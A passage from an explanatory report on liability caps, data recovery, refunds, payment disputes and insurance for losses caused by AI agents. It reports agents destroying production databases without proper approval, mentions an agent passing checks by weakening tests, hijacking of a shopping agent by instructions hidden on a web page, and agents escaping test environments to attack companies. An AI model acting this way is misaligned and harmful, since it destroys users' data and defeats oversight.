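The customer can add together only the caps in contracts it has signed. If the dental software company paid Anysphere $12,000 and its cloud provider $6,000 in the past year, and both contracts cap liability at twelve months' fees, it could recover at most $18,000 from the two. It cannot add a cap from Anthropic, with which it has no contract. Using a model from SpaceXAI would not raise the total either, because Anysphere and its affiliates share a single cap.

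Caps higher up the chain protect the model developer most when one fault harms many customers. Suppose a small tool vendor has 100 customers, each paying $10,000 a year, and pays a model developer $200,000 a year. A faulty model update makes the agent delete data at 50 of these customers, and each loses $100,000. For simplicity, assume that the vendor and the developer are both at fault, the contracts exclude none of these losses, and each supplier pays up to its cap.

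| Party | Most it receives | Most it pays out | Share of the $5 million loss it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 customers | $500,000 from the vendor | Nothing | $4.5 million |
| Tool vendor | $200,000 from the developer | $500,000 to customers | $300,000 |
| Model developer | Nothing | $200,000 to the vendor | $200,000 |

The developer bears 4% of a loss that its update caused. If the update had harmed only one customer, the vendor would have owed $10,000 and could have tried to recover all of it from the developer, because $10,000 is well below the developer's cap. The vendor is left with a large share only when many claims arrive at once. The exclusions in real contracts would make the vendor worse off, because the developer could argue that the vendor's payments to its customers are an indirect loss.

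The cap on the developer's liability rises with the vendor's spending on models. If the vendor switches to a cheaper model, the cap falls, even if that model is more likely to delete things.

The customer often has customers of its own. The dental software company should compare the terms it gives the clinics with the terms it gets from its suppliers. If it promised the clinics full compensation for lost appointments, it pays whatever it can't recover from its suppliers. It could lower its own cap, but then the clinics would bear more of the loss.

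### What large customers negotiate

Small customers usually have to accept the published terms, but a large one can ask the vendor to change them, and the standard contracts show where to record the change. The order form takes priority over the general agreement at Anysphere and in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, which also generally protects a signed order form from later changes to the terms. Anthropic requires both parties to sign an amendment. Railway's enterprise agreement takes priority over other documents, so a customer there would want to amend the agreement itself rather than rely on a line in an order.

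Large customers commonly ask for a cap of several years' fees or a fixed sum, and for a "super-cap", a higher limit for one named risk, usually a data breach. The super-cap may not apply to an agent's mistake, because lawyers often define a data breach as unauthorized access or disclosure. An agent that deletes records with the customer's own key may not have let anyone else see them. To cover that loss, the contract would need to name loss of data as well.

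Customers can also waste effort negotiating a higher cap. If the dental software company persuaded Anysphere to raise its cap from $12,000 to $1 million, the business agreement would still exclude lost data and lost revenue. A better amendment would raise the cap and define the reasonable cost of restoring records as a recoverable direct loss. It might also require the vendor to preserve logs after an incident, since a customer that cannot prove what failed gains little from a high cap.

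A vendor is likely to want something in return for a higher cap, such as a higher price or a rule that the agent may not touch production systems without approval. That rule could improve safety more than the higher cap would.

### How common the clauses are

Caps are common in online contracts, whether or not the product uses AI. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* reports clauses that limit liability at 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or 81%. Not all of these platforms are AI companies. The count is automated, so it may have missed caps at some of the other 67, and it doesn't show how high the caps are. Anyscale, for example, caps what it owes at a year's payments or $100, whichever is more.

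Treude's comparison of 14 policy documents, described earlier, is narrower but more useful on agents, because it examines who is responsible for what coding tools do. Together, the two counts suggest that vendors are applying an old software practice to a product that can do more damage on its own. Unlike a word processor, which might lose a document, an agent under the same cap could search for a key to the customer's database.

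### The case for caps, and the reply

Vendors defend caps partly by their effect on price. Anysphere tells individual users that it would not offer the service on these terms without the limits, and Anthropic calls its limits an "essential basis of the bargain". The argument has merit, because a developer selling model access for a few dollars does not know whether a customer will use it to rename holiday photos or edit a hospital's records. If the developer had to compensate everyone in full, it would need to charge the photo customer for some of the hospital's risk or investigate each customer before selling access.

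The more often agents cause serious losses, the more full compensation would add to the price. If one customer in 10,000 lost $100,000 each year, the vendor would need to charge each customer about $10 a year to cover it, or $1,000 if the rate were one in 100. These rates are hypothetical, and public incident collections can't be used to calculate real ones. Vendors can estimate the rates better than customers can, which makes the argument about low prices hard for an outsider to check.

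The argument that vendors can't foresee a customer's losses is a weaker defense of the clauses as written, because *Hadley v Baxendale* already protects suppliers from unusual losses they had no reason to expect. Anthropic, Anysphere and Railway all apply their limits even to foreseeable losses, so a customer could tell the vendor what its database is worth and still face the same cap. Vendors that only wanted protection from surprises could offer a higher limit to customers who disclose the risk and pay for the extra coverage.

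The strongest argument for leaving some of the loss with the customer is that the customer controls permissions and backups, and might neglect them if the vendor paid for every deletion. But the customer doesn't train the model or maintain the approval screen. A cap based on fees limits the vendor's payment equally whether the customer left a key exposed or the vendor's approval screen failed. The intellectual-property indemnities follow control more closely, since Anthropic's covers claims about its training data, which customers did not choose.

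Some limit on liability may also be justified even when the vendor is clearly at fault. One faulty model update could harm thousands of businesses in a day, and unlimited claims could bankrupt the vendor before it paid most of them. This supports a substantial cap that the vendor can insure or fund, but not necessarily one equal to a year of subscription fees.

### When courts refuse to enforce the limits

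Courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, especially when both sides had lawyers and could negotiate. They are more willing to intervene when a supplier hid the clause, the other side had no real choice, or the result is extremely one-sided. US lawyers call such a term unconscionable. A consumer usually has a better chance of proving unconscionability than a software company that clicked through terms it could have read. European law sets stricter limits.

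How far a contract protects a supplier also depends on the supplier's conduct. California law, which governs the standard US contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Railway, does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or willful injury. Many US courts also refuse to let contracts protect grossly negligent suppliers, though the rules vary by state. A supplier that knew its read-only mode allowed deletions and kept selling it without a warning would be more exposed than one that learned of the bug from the customer's complaint.

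Under US sales law, a buyer may also be able to seek other remedies if the limited remedy in a contract has "failed of its essential purpose", as when a seller promises only to repair a product and then cannot repair it. Anthropic, Anysphere and OpenAI all state that their limits apply even then. Courts do not always agree on the effect of such wording, or on how far rules for goods apply to online services.

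A cap generally binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic's terms apply its limits to tort claims, which cover wrongs such as negligence that do not depend on a contract, and to strict product liability claims, which require a defective product but no proof of carelessness. The limits therefore restrict what Anysphere could claim from Anthropic under any legal theory. A clinic that never accepted Anthropic's terms is not bound by the cap, but it would still have to show that Anthropic is liable to it.

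## Recovering without a lawsuit: restoration, support, refunds and payment disputes

A customer can ask for its data back, a refund or a reversed payment without proving that anyone was at fault. The cloud provider holds any surviving copy of the data, the company that charged for the agent's work decides on refunds, and a bank or card issuer handles disputed purchases. The customer should ask for the data first, because cloud providers delete old copies on a schedule.

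### Getting the data back

In February 2026, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code destroyed the database of DataTalks.Club, an online school, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the school's founder, Alexey Grigorev, explains that he had asked the agent to remove some duplicate systems. The agent loaded an old file that listed the school's live systems, proposed a command that would destroy everything on the list, and ran it when he didn't object. He expected to restore the data from a nightly backup, but those had disappeared with the database.

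Grigorev hosted the school on AWS. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says his support plan did not let him open a technical ticket. He upgraded around midnight, which added about 10% to his bill, and staff replied in 40 minutes. AWS still had a snapshot, or saved copy, that his account no longer showed, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

He couldn't have counted on this, because AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says only that recovery "might be possible for up to six days" after an accidental deletion, and advises customers to contact support immediately. Copies the customer chose to keep are more dependable. But whoever deletes an AWS database decides whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups, so an agent that deletes one makes those choices. AWS charges for storing both. AWS also offers deletion protection, which blocks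 a deletion until someone switches it off. It is on by default for databases created through AWS's website, so one that an agent creates by command may lack it.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents the 48-hour deletion delay that followed the PocketOS incident as protection against "an overeager agent". The customer still has to restore the volume within those 48 hours. Railway emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators, according to its support bot in the thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. A customer who waits for a human reply could miss the deadline, because Railway's *Support* page promises Pro customers help only "usually within 72 hours".

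Delaying a volume's deletion also doesn't protect data erased from a volume that remains in place. In September 2026 pernorrgren reported in *Volume data loss* that the tables holding a live app's users and courses were suddenly empty, though the thread does not establish the cause. Railway's bot answered that the volume was healthy and that it could not recover the contents because the customer had never enabled backups. A user without backups would be in the same position if an agent emptied a table.

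Railway sells two kinds of protection against this. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly copies, and its *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a continuous record that lets a customer return to a chosen moment, such as the minute before the agent started. Customers must switch on the continuous record in advance. Microsoft says its Azure Backup service keeps deleted backups for another 14 days at no charge.

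| Recovery option | How long it lasts | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS retained backups | The retention period the customer had set | Storage | Whoever deletes the database can decline them |
| AWS support | Perhaps six days after deletion | A paid support plan | AWS does not promise it |
| Railway delayed deletion | 48 hours | None listed | Does not cover emptied tables |
| Railway scheduled backups | 6, 27 or 89 days | Storage | Wiping the volume deletes them |
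| Railway point-in-time recovery | About 4 weeks for Postgres databases, 7 days for MySQL | Storage and data transfer | Cannot reach back before the customer enabled it |
| Azure Backup | 14 days after someone deletes a backup | None | Helps only customers who already had backups |

Most of these copies sit in the same account as the original, where an agent with a powerful key may be able to reach them. Grigorev now keeps additional copies outside the system that manages his database. Every night, a script builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it, so he would soon notice if a backup didn't work. He then stops that database and pays only for its storage.

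### What support staff will do

AWS sells support separately from its cloud services, while Anthropic includes support in its plans. The prices and response times below come from AWS and its support FAQ, and the Anthropic rows come from Anthropic's *How to get support*.

| Plan | Price of support | Response to the most urgent cases | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Basic | Free | No technical cases | Documentation, forums, billing help |
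| AWS Business Support+ | $29 a month, or 9% of the first $10,000 of monthly charges and less above that, whichever is greater | 30 minutes | Engineers by phone or chat |
| AWS Enterprise Support | From $5,000 a month | 15 minutes | The same, plus a designated account manager |
| AWS Unified Operations | From $50,000 a month | 5 minutes | The same, plus specialists who know the customer's systems |
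| Anthropic, free users | Free | No figure | Documentation and a support bot |
| Anthropic, Pro and Max users, and owners of Team and Enterprise plans | Included | No figure; varies by plan and severity | The bot, then written replies from staff |

AWS's cheapest paid support plan, Business Support+, is good value for a small business after a deletion. The dental software company pays its cloud provider $6,000 a year, or $500 a month. If that provider were AWS, the plan would cost $45 a month, and the company could buy it after the deletion, as Grigorev did with the older plan. AWS requires a minimum of 30 days and may refuse customers who repeatedly sign up and cancel. At Railway, a $500-a-month customer can't buy faster replies separately, because the one-hour acknowledgment comes with Business Class, which requires $5,000 a month in spending.

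Even expensive support consists mainly of advice. AWS staff do not debug a customer's software, they can only watch when they share a screen, and the $50,000 plan does not include anyone to operate the customer's systems. In Grigorev's case, AWS restored the snapshot, which only AWS could reach, and he rebuilt the servers and the database himself.

Anthropic's staff have less to restore, because Claude Code usually works on data that the customer or a cloud provider stores. They can investigate a fault or a bill, but an engineer on a Team plan whose agent has just deleted something may not be able to reach them. Ordinary members get only the bot and have to ask an owner or administrator to escalate. Anthropic's support guide also lists no numerical response times and doesn't mention help with damage caused by an agent. A customer whose data has been deleted is better off contacting the cloud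 provider first, and can ask Anthropic or the tool vendor for logs in the meantime.

Other AI companies do publish response times. The *Enterprise Support Policy* of OpenHands, which makes a coding agent, sets a target of 16 weekday hours for the most severe problems on its standard plan and one hour at any time on its premium plan. When Replit both supplies the agent and hosts the database, a customer has only one support team to call, which is convenient but leaves the customer dependent on that team's response. In *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a Replit user wrote that the agent had deleted a client's database twice. After 24 hours without help, the user worried that the period for recovering it would run out.

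### Refunds when the agent fails

Customers usually pay for an agent's failed work. Replit's *Billing and refunds* makes AI usage charges non-refundable because Replit has already used the computing power. Support staff may refund a subscription fee, depending on the account and plan. Ordinary customers can expect this policy rather than the kind of refund Jason Lemkin was offered.

Customers usually pay for the repair as well. In *Where is the refund policy for bugs the agent creates*, a Replit customer described three days of a blank screen while the agent worked on a bug that the customer said it had created. The customer asked for compensation, and support pointed to the billing page. Replit charges by the complexity of each request, so a bug fix typically costs less than a complex build. But a customer may need several attempts, and a failed attempt uses computing power too.

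Replit treats its own billing mistakes differently. Its *Effort-Based Pricing Recap* describes an error on July 11, 2025, after which the company identified everyone affected and refunded the full cost of the work involved without waiting for requests. Replit could find those customers from its billing records, but finding everyone whose agent had done poor work would have required someone to judge the work.

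Vendors have a reasonable argument for refusing refunds. A run can fail because the customer's request was vague or their code was already broken, and free retries would encourage customers to start ambitious jobs carelessly. The argument is weaker when the vendor's records show that the agent broke something that worked an hour earlier. A vendor could refund those repairs without promising that every run will succeed. Until one does, customers can limit their costs by setting a spending cap, which Replit offers, and by using Replit's free mode for repairs when their allowance permits.

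### Why service credits rarely apply

Some contracts include a service-level agreement, in which the vendor promises a certain level of performance, usually availability, and gives the customer a credit if it falls short. If the dental software company's host owed a 10% credit for a month with too much downtime, the company would get $50 off its next bill.

An agent's deletion seldom triggers even this. The cloud provider's systems and the model were both available, and the systems carried out the deletion correctly. *Together Support*, from the model-hosting company Together AI, gives "endpoint down" as an example of a critical problem, and OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* sells faster and steadier responses. A model can meet both companies' standards and still delete the wrong database.

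Many small customers have no service-level agreement (SLA). In bpsystem's thread *SLA that Railway offers*, a Railway employee confirmed that the Pro plan doesn't include one and that enterprise customers can negotiate their own.

Vendors prefer to promise availability partly because they can measure it from their own logs, whereas deciding whether an agent's action was wrong usually requires asking what the customer wanted. But some wrong actions would be just as easy to count. If a customer requires approval for every deletion and the agent deletes something without it, the log should contain a deletion with no matching approval. A vendor could offer a fixed credit for each such deletion, which would give it a direct reason to fix a faulty approval screen.

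### Charging by usage, subscription or outcome

A vendor's pricing determines whether it gains or loses money when its agent fails. Under a flat subscription, the vendor pays for the computing power that retries use. Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* argues that agents made this unsustainable because they can use far more computing power than a person typing questions. On Anthropic's usage-based Enterprise plans, the seat fee covers only access, and Anthropic bills separately for every token, a small unit of text, so the customer pays for retries.

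A third method is to charge only when the agent succeeds. The software company Intercom makes Fin, the bot that first answers Anthropic's customers. In 2025 Intercom charged businesses $0.99 for each customer conversation that Fin resolved and nothing for the rest.

To compare the three methods, suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations a month and each attempt costs the vendor $0.40 in computing. The agent resolves 700 at the first attempt. It retries the other 300, fails again, and passes them to the business's staff. The 1,300 attempts cost the vendor $520. All the figures except the $0.99 are invented.

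| Charging method | Revenue | Profit | Profit if every first attempt succeeded | What each failed conversation does to profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage, $0.60 per attempt | $780 | $260 | $200 | Adds $0.20 |
| Subscription, $700 a month | $700 | $180 | $300 | Costs $0.40 |
| Outcome, $0.99 per resolution | $693 | $173 | $590 | Costs $1.39 |

A vendor that charges by usage earns more when its agent fails, because the customer pays for the second attempt, at least until customers leave. A vendor that charges a subscription bears the cost of the second attempt itself, and one that charges by outcome also loses the fee. A later section covers an economic model of how usage and subscription fees affect developers' choices.

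Outcome pricing has a serious gap, however, because the vendor loses $1.39 on a failed conversation no matter how much harm the agent does. Suppose the agent wrongly tells a shopper that a $300 purchase is refundable, and the business decides to honor the promise. The shopper leaves satisfied, so the conversation counts as resolved, and the business owes the vendor $0.99 on top of the $300 it loses.

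The definition of success can also favor the vendor. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the person confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. Some people leave because they have given up. If 100 of the 300 people the agent failed in the example had done so, the vendor could have billed another $99. A short counting period has a similar effect, because someone who comes back with the same problem a week later may generate a second fee. If a coding agent's vendor defines success as passing the software's tests, an agent allowed to edit the tests could pass by weakening them.

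Buyers can ask for a stricter definition of "resolved". They might exclude cases where the customer returns with the same problem within a week, or have their own staff check a random sample of "resolved" cases and reduce the bill by the share that was wrongly marked. This is practical for a support desk with thousands of short conversations, but would be much harder for a database migration, where a mistake might not appear for months.

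Some vendors add a performance guarantee, such as the one of up to $1 million that Intercom has advertised for Fin. The value of such a guarantee to a buyer depends on which resolution rate triggers payment, over what period, how many conversations the buyer must run through the agent to qualify, and whether the vendor pays additional money or only refunds fees. A guaranteed resolution rate does not measure the cost of wrong answers.

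### When a shopping agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to find a winter coat for under $150, and it orders one for $400. The easiest remedy is to return the coat. In the European Union, consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, with exceptions for custom-made goods and for hotel rooms or tickets for a particular date. US federal law has no equivalent right for ordinary online purchases, so the shopper depends on the store's return policy.

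If the store refuses, the shopper can turn to the bank or card issuer, as OpenAI directs users to do when their agents make payment errors. The bank will ask whether the shopper authorized the payment, which the shopper could have done without wanting that coat.

For debit cards and bank transfers, US rules treat a payment as unauthorized if another person made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The rules make an exception for anyone the consumer gave the card or login details to. Under the official commentary, if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer bears the loss until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rules were written for people, so a bank dealing with a software agent could treat its payment as the shopper's own, or compare the agent to a friend who borrowed the card. The shopper would probably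 lose either way, even with clear proof of the $150 limit.

The shopper has a better case if a criminal took control of the agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page. The bank might still argue that the shopper handed over the card details, but the shopper never gave the criminal any authority.

Credit cards give US consumers somewhat more protection. The law limits their liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use is authorized if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's conduct made the purchase look authorized to others, and connecting a card to a shopping agent may well create it. Cardholders also generally have 60 days from the statement to dispute a charge for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. This does not help much with the coat, because the merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

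A store's terms can't take away federal protections for debit payments, because the law voids such waivers. But Target's clause treating an agent's purchases as authorized may still be evidence that the shopper gave the agent permission.

Under European payment law, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented in the way they had agreed with their bank. Otherwise, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. For many online payments, the bank must also verify the payer with two separate checks and tie the approval to a specific amount and recipient. A shopper who approves "$400 to this store" on a phone has authorized the payment, even if the agent picked the wrong coat and the shopper didn't read the screen. Authorization is harder to determine when an agent pays under a standing permission. The shopper could argue that a permission limited to $150 was not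 consent to pay $400, and this argument is stronger if the bank itself recorded the limit.

The card networks have started to record the limits shoppers set on their agents. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both replace the card number with a digital token for the agent and let the shopper control what the agent may spend. Visa said the information agents share about a purchase would help it manage disputes. In September 2025, Google introduced a protocol in which the shopper digitally signs a record of the instructions or of the final shopping cart. Its partners included Mastercard and American Express.

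As announced, these programs provided better evidence but no new right to a refund when an agent makes an honest mistake. The evidence could help the shopper if they had signed a $150 limit that the agent exceeded, or the store if they had signed only an instruction to "buy me a good coat."

When the shopper wins a card dispute, the merchant often pays. The card issuer takes the $400 back through the merchant's bank, which is called a chargeback. The merchant may also owe a dispute fee, and it loses the coat if the shopper doesn't return it. If the shopper reports the purchase as fraud, card network rules generally make an online merchant bear the loss unless it used extra authentication, in which case the card issuer bears it. Many merchants don't contest small disputes, because gathering the evidence costs more than the sale was worth.

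The agent's vendor is not a party to the chargeback and normally pays nothing, although its software chose the coat. The merchant had no part in that choice. It could ask shoppers to confirm large orders from agents themselves, which would catch some mistakes, but it might lose sales to a store that lets agents check out without interruption.

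## Claiming on insurance, and what insurers ask for in return

A customer that still has a loss after restoration and refunds can claim on its insurance. Businesses usually hold several policies, each covering only certain events. The dental software company will struggle to match its claim to a policy, because its own agent deleted the company's data with a key its engineers had supplied.

### Which policies cover a deletion

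The table shows how four common business policies usually respond. Wording varies between insurers, so the company would need to check its own.

| Policy | What it usually pays for | The company's deleted records | A clinic's claim for lost income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Losses and claims after a security breach, and sometimes after an accidental system failure | Perhaps, if accidental failures include deleted data | Perhaps, if the deletion counts as a breach |
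| Professional liability | Clients' claims that the company's service was faulty | No | Probably |
| General liability | Claims for injury, physical damage and harms such as defamation | No | No |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against managers over how they ran the company | No | No |

Most cyber insurance policies, which seem the natural place to claim for lost data, assume a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes down a server. A Reuters report of August 27, 2026, republished in Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, explains that an agent can cause a loss without any such event when it uses access the company deliberately gave it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla AI sells AI insurance, told Reuters that the harder cases have "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized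 credential use". At PocketOS, for instance, the agent's token was valid, so an insurer could argue that nobody broke in.

The dental company has a better chance if its policy also covers accidental system failures. Some policies extend this to data that employees delete by mistake. The insurer might argue that an agent is not an employee. The company could reply that an engineer made the mistake by running the agent where it could find the key.

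Wider wording like this could explain the $30,000 payment in the earlier example. After the cloud provider found an old copy, the company still had $20,000 of rebuilding costs and $40,000 of lost subscriptions. Suppose the insurer accepts all the rebuilding costs but only $20,000 of the lost subscriptions, because the other clients canceled after the service was running again. It then subtracts a $10,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears. If the policy covered only breaches, the insurer would pay nothing, and the company would bear $59,500 instead of $29,500.

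Professional liability insurance, which technology companies often call errors and omissions cover, pays only when a client makes a claim. It could compensate a clinic for a day's lost income but not the company for its own staff's overtime. These policies often exclude liability that a company has only because it promised more than the law requires. If the company guaranteed full compensation for lost appointments, it might have to pay part of that compensation itself. Most policies cover claims made while the policy is in force, so the company should tell its insurer about the deletion before the clinics complain.

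General liability insurance rarely helps, because standard US policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property. It could apply if the missing records led a dentist to prescribe a drug that a patient was allergic to, since the claim would then involve an injury. Directors' insurance could apply if investors sued the managers for saying that a person approved everything the agent did. Jones Day (2026) likewise notes that directors' and cyber policies may cover claims that a company overstated its AI capabilities.

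Insurers are reluctant to say publicly which policy pays. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, describes a September report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM with four scenarios: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms an outsider, and an outage at an AI provider. The report states that each scenario involves different policies, but it does not specify which ones. None of the scenarios involves a company losing its own data because of its own agent.

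### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Many older policies do not mention AI but may still pay for AI losses, which is a form of silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover. They also say that insurers cannot see this exposure, so the figure can only be a rough estimate.

Silent cover can help a customer because it may pay for a loss without a special AI policy. But neither side knows how a court would read the old wording until someone has a loss. It also doesn't reward safeguards. If an insurer doesn't ask about agents, a company that gives its agent access to everything pays the same premium as one that restricts its agent to a test database.

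Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms that many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). The other two each remove part of this cover.

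The version for product claims, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence. It defines this as a trained system or model "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. A coding agent built on a language model easily fits this definition. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one of the causes of a loss.

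These forms would change little for the dental company, because its general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid for deleted data anyway. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley could cost it much more. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Berkley wrote the exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies, and a clinic's claim would normally fall under professional liability. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the wording, which removes cover for the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person". The exclusion could therefore apply to a supplier's use of AI that the company knew nothing about.

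It is still unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, a founder of Testudo, which sells cover for excluded AI risks, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO forms immediately. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, who had helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, had seen more insurers file to use them, but no leading court case had yet interpreted one. She expected some insurers to hold back because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover.

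Customers can sometimes negotiate narrower exclusions. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes a real exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI, and advises policyholders to challenge such wording. The dental company could ask its insurer to exclude only the AI products the company sells, and still cover mistakes its engineers make with coding tools.

### How cyber insurers are changing their wording

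By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. The attacks caused no reported damage, but they raised the question of whether an AI agent counts as an attacker under a cyber policy. Reuters interviewed eight executives, as well as analysts, and reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording.

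A company attacked by someone else's agent should usually have a good claim, because the agent entered its systems without permission. The insurer might object if the policy defines an attacker as a person or requires malicious intent. It is less clear whether a company can claim when its own agent causes the breach, because that agent may have had permission to be there at the start. In an example from the Reuters report, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through the systems and exposes sensitive data.

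Most cyber insurers are clarifying their cover rather than removing it. QBE's Serene Davis told Reuters that losses stay covered if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley confirmed in September that its cyber insurance explicitly covers AI risks, according to Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026). These clarifications help the victim of an AI-assisted attack more than they help the dental company, which has not suffered a conventional cyber incident.

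The company's position could get worse, because some insurers are discussing an exclusion for agents that act as designed but make a costly decision, which they may classify as a non-cyber event. Another proposed exclusion would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many organizations. Before renewing its policy, the company should ask for wording that expressly covers data deleted by software using valid credentials, because it will get a clearer answer then than after a deletion.

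### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell affirmative cover, which explicitly covers specified AI losses. Trout and colleagues report that stand-alone policies have limits of up to $50 million, but that they are expensive, in short supply and often narrow.

Big I described Testudo's policy for businesses that use other companies' AI systems shortly before its planned launch at the end of 2025. The policy covers outsiders' claims for financial loss caused by errors in AI outputs, as well as claims for injury, property damage, defamation, intellectual-property infringement and leaked data. Testudo sells it as a Lloyd's coverholder, on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, and those insurers bear the losses. Testudo would not initially insure AI developers and vendors, including those that customize a model to make a product.

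This policy might pay a clinic that lost a day's income, but it would not pay the dental company to rebuild its own records. If the company built a booking agent on Claude and sold it to clinics, it might no longer qualify for the policy. Testudo promised not to require invasive or time-consuming audits. That makes the policy easier to buy, but Testudo would learn less about whether a customer's agent can delete a live database.

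The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), by contrast, requires frequent testing under its standard, AIUC-1, which *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) describes as backed by insurance underwriting. To earn a certificate, a company must have specified technical safeguards and pass performance tests every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. Frequent testing suits agents because a customer may change the model, permissions and tools several times during a one-year policy.

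Harbor, a San Francisco startup, aims to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It launched in October 2026 with $10 million in funding, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). Harbor would have a direct financial reason to block a deletion, which a tool vendor protected by its contract may lack. But a few large claims could exhaust the $10 million unless other insurers shared the risk.

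Small businesses gained another option in November, when Cowbell launched a stand-alone agent liability policy. It addresses situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies, according to *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026). As with Testudo's cover, a buyer should check whether it pays only for claims by others or also for the buyer's own lost data. Other insurers add AI cover to existing products. CFC did this for its intellectual-property insurance in September, according to *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026).

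Insurers generally quote each customer a price for AI cover instead of publishing one. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated AI cover. This shows interest, but respondents did not have to buy anything.

### What the insurer can recover from the vendor

After paying the dental company $30,000, the insurer can pursue Anysphere, the tool vendor, through subrogation, which means taking over the dental company's claim. The limits on that claim still apply, so the insurer could recover at most $12,000 (a year's fees) and quite possibly nothing.

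Even the $12,000 might not go to the insurer. The company still has $29,500 of uninsured losses, and many US states let a policyholder recover its full losses before the insurer gets anything, unless the policy says otherwise. An insurer has little reason to pay lawyers to pursue $12,000 that its customer might collect.

A customer can also damage its insurer's claim by accident. Insurers usually accept limits that the customer agreed to before the loss, such as the cap in a vendor's standard terms, but giving up rights afterward is riskier. If Anysphere offered the $500 refund in exchange for a promise not to sue, the customer should ask its insurer before signing, because that promise could cost it the $30,000.

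The caps still apply when one insurer covers many customers. In the earlier example of a faulty model update, 50 customers lost a total of $5 million, and the tool vendor owed them at most $500,000. An insurer that had paid all 50 in full could recover no more than 10% of its payout from the vendor. It could try suing the model developer instead, but it would need a legal basis, which the next section discusses.

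Insurers therefore recover little of the cost from the vendor through subrogation. Insurance mostly spreads one customer's loss across everyone who pays premiums to the same insurer. It could still put pressure on vendors if insurers charged customers more for using riskier tools, or if a vendor's own insurer required safeguards.

### Setting a premium that rewards safeguards

Whether premiums can reward safeguards depends on how accurately insurers can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. Trout and colleagues propose a method for telling them apart in their July 2026 paper. They have an interest in the answer because the lead author works for AIUC and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers. They disclose the conflict over AIUC-1, but AIUC's business would also benefit from the additional testing they argue for.

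Their formula is:

**Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is its likelihood per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two terms adjust for the agent's design and the customer's industry. The accumulation term adds a charge for the chance that many customers have losses at once.

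Suppose the dental company's agent performs 20,000 tasks a year, and one task in a million causes a $100,000 deletion. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 because the company keeps outside backups and restricts its keys, by 1.2 because it handles health records, and by 1.25 for accumulation. That gives $2,400, and a 20% profit margin raises the premium to $3,000. Without the discount for safeguards it would be $3,750, so the safeguards save the company $750 a year. (All these figures are invented.)

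The 20% discount is realistic by the standards of cyber insurance, where Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. The probability is harder to estimate, because past claims are scarce and the technology changes too quickly for them to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating it by testing each agent under normal working conditions.

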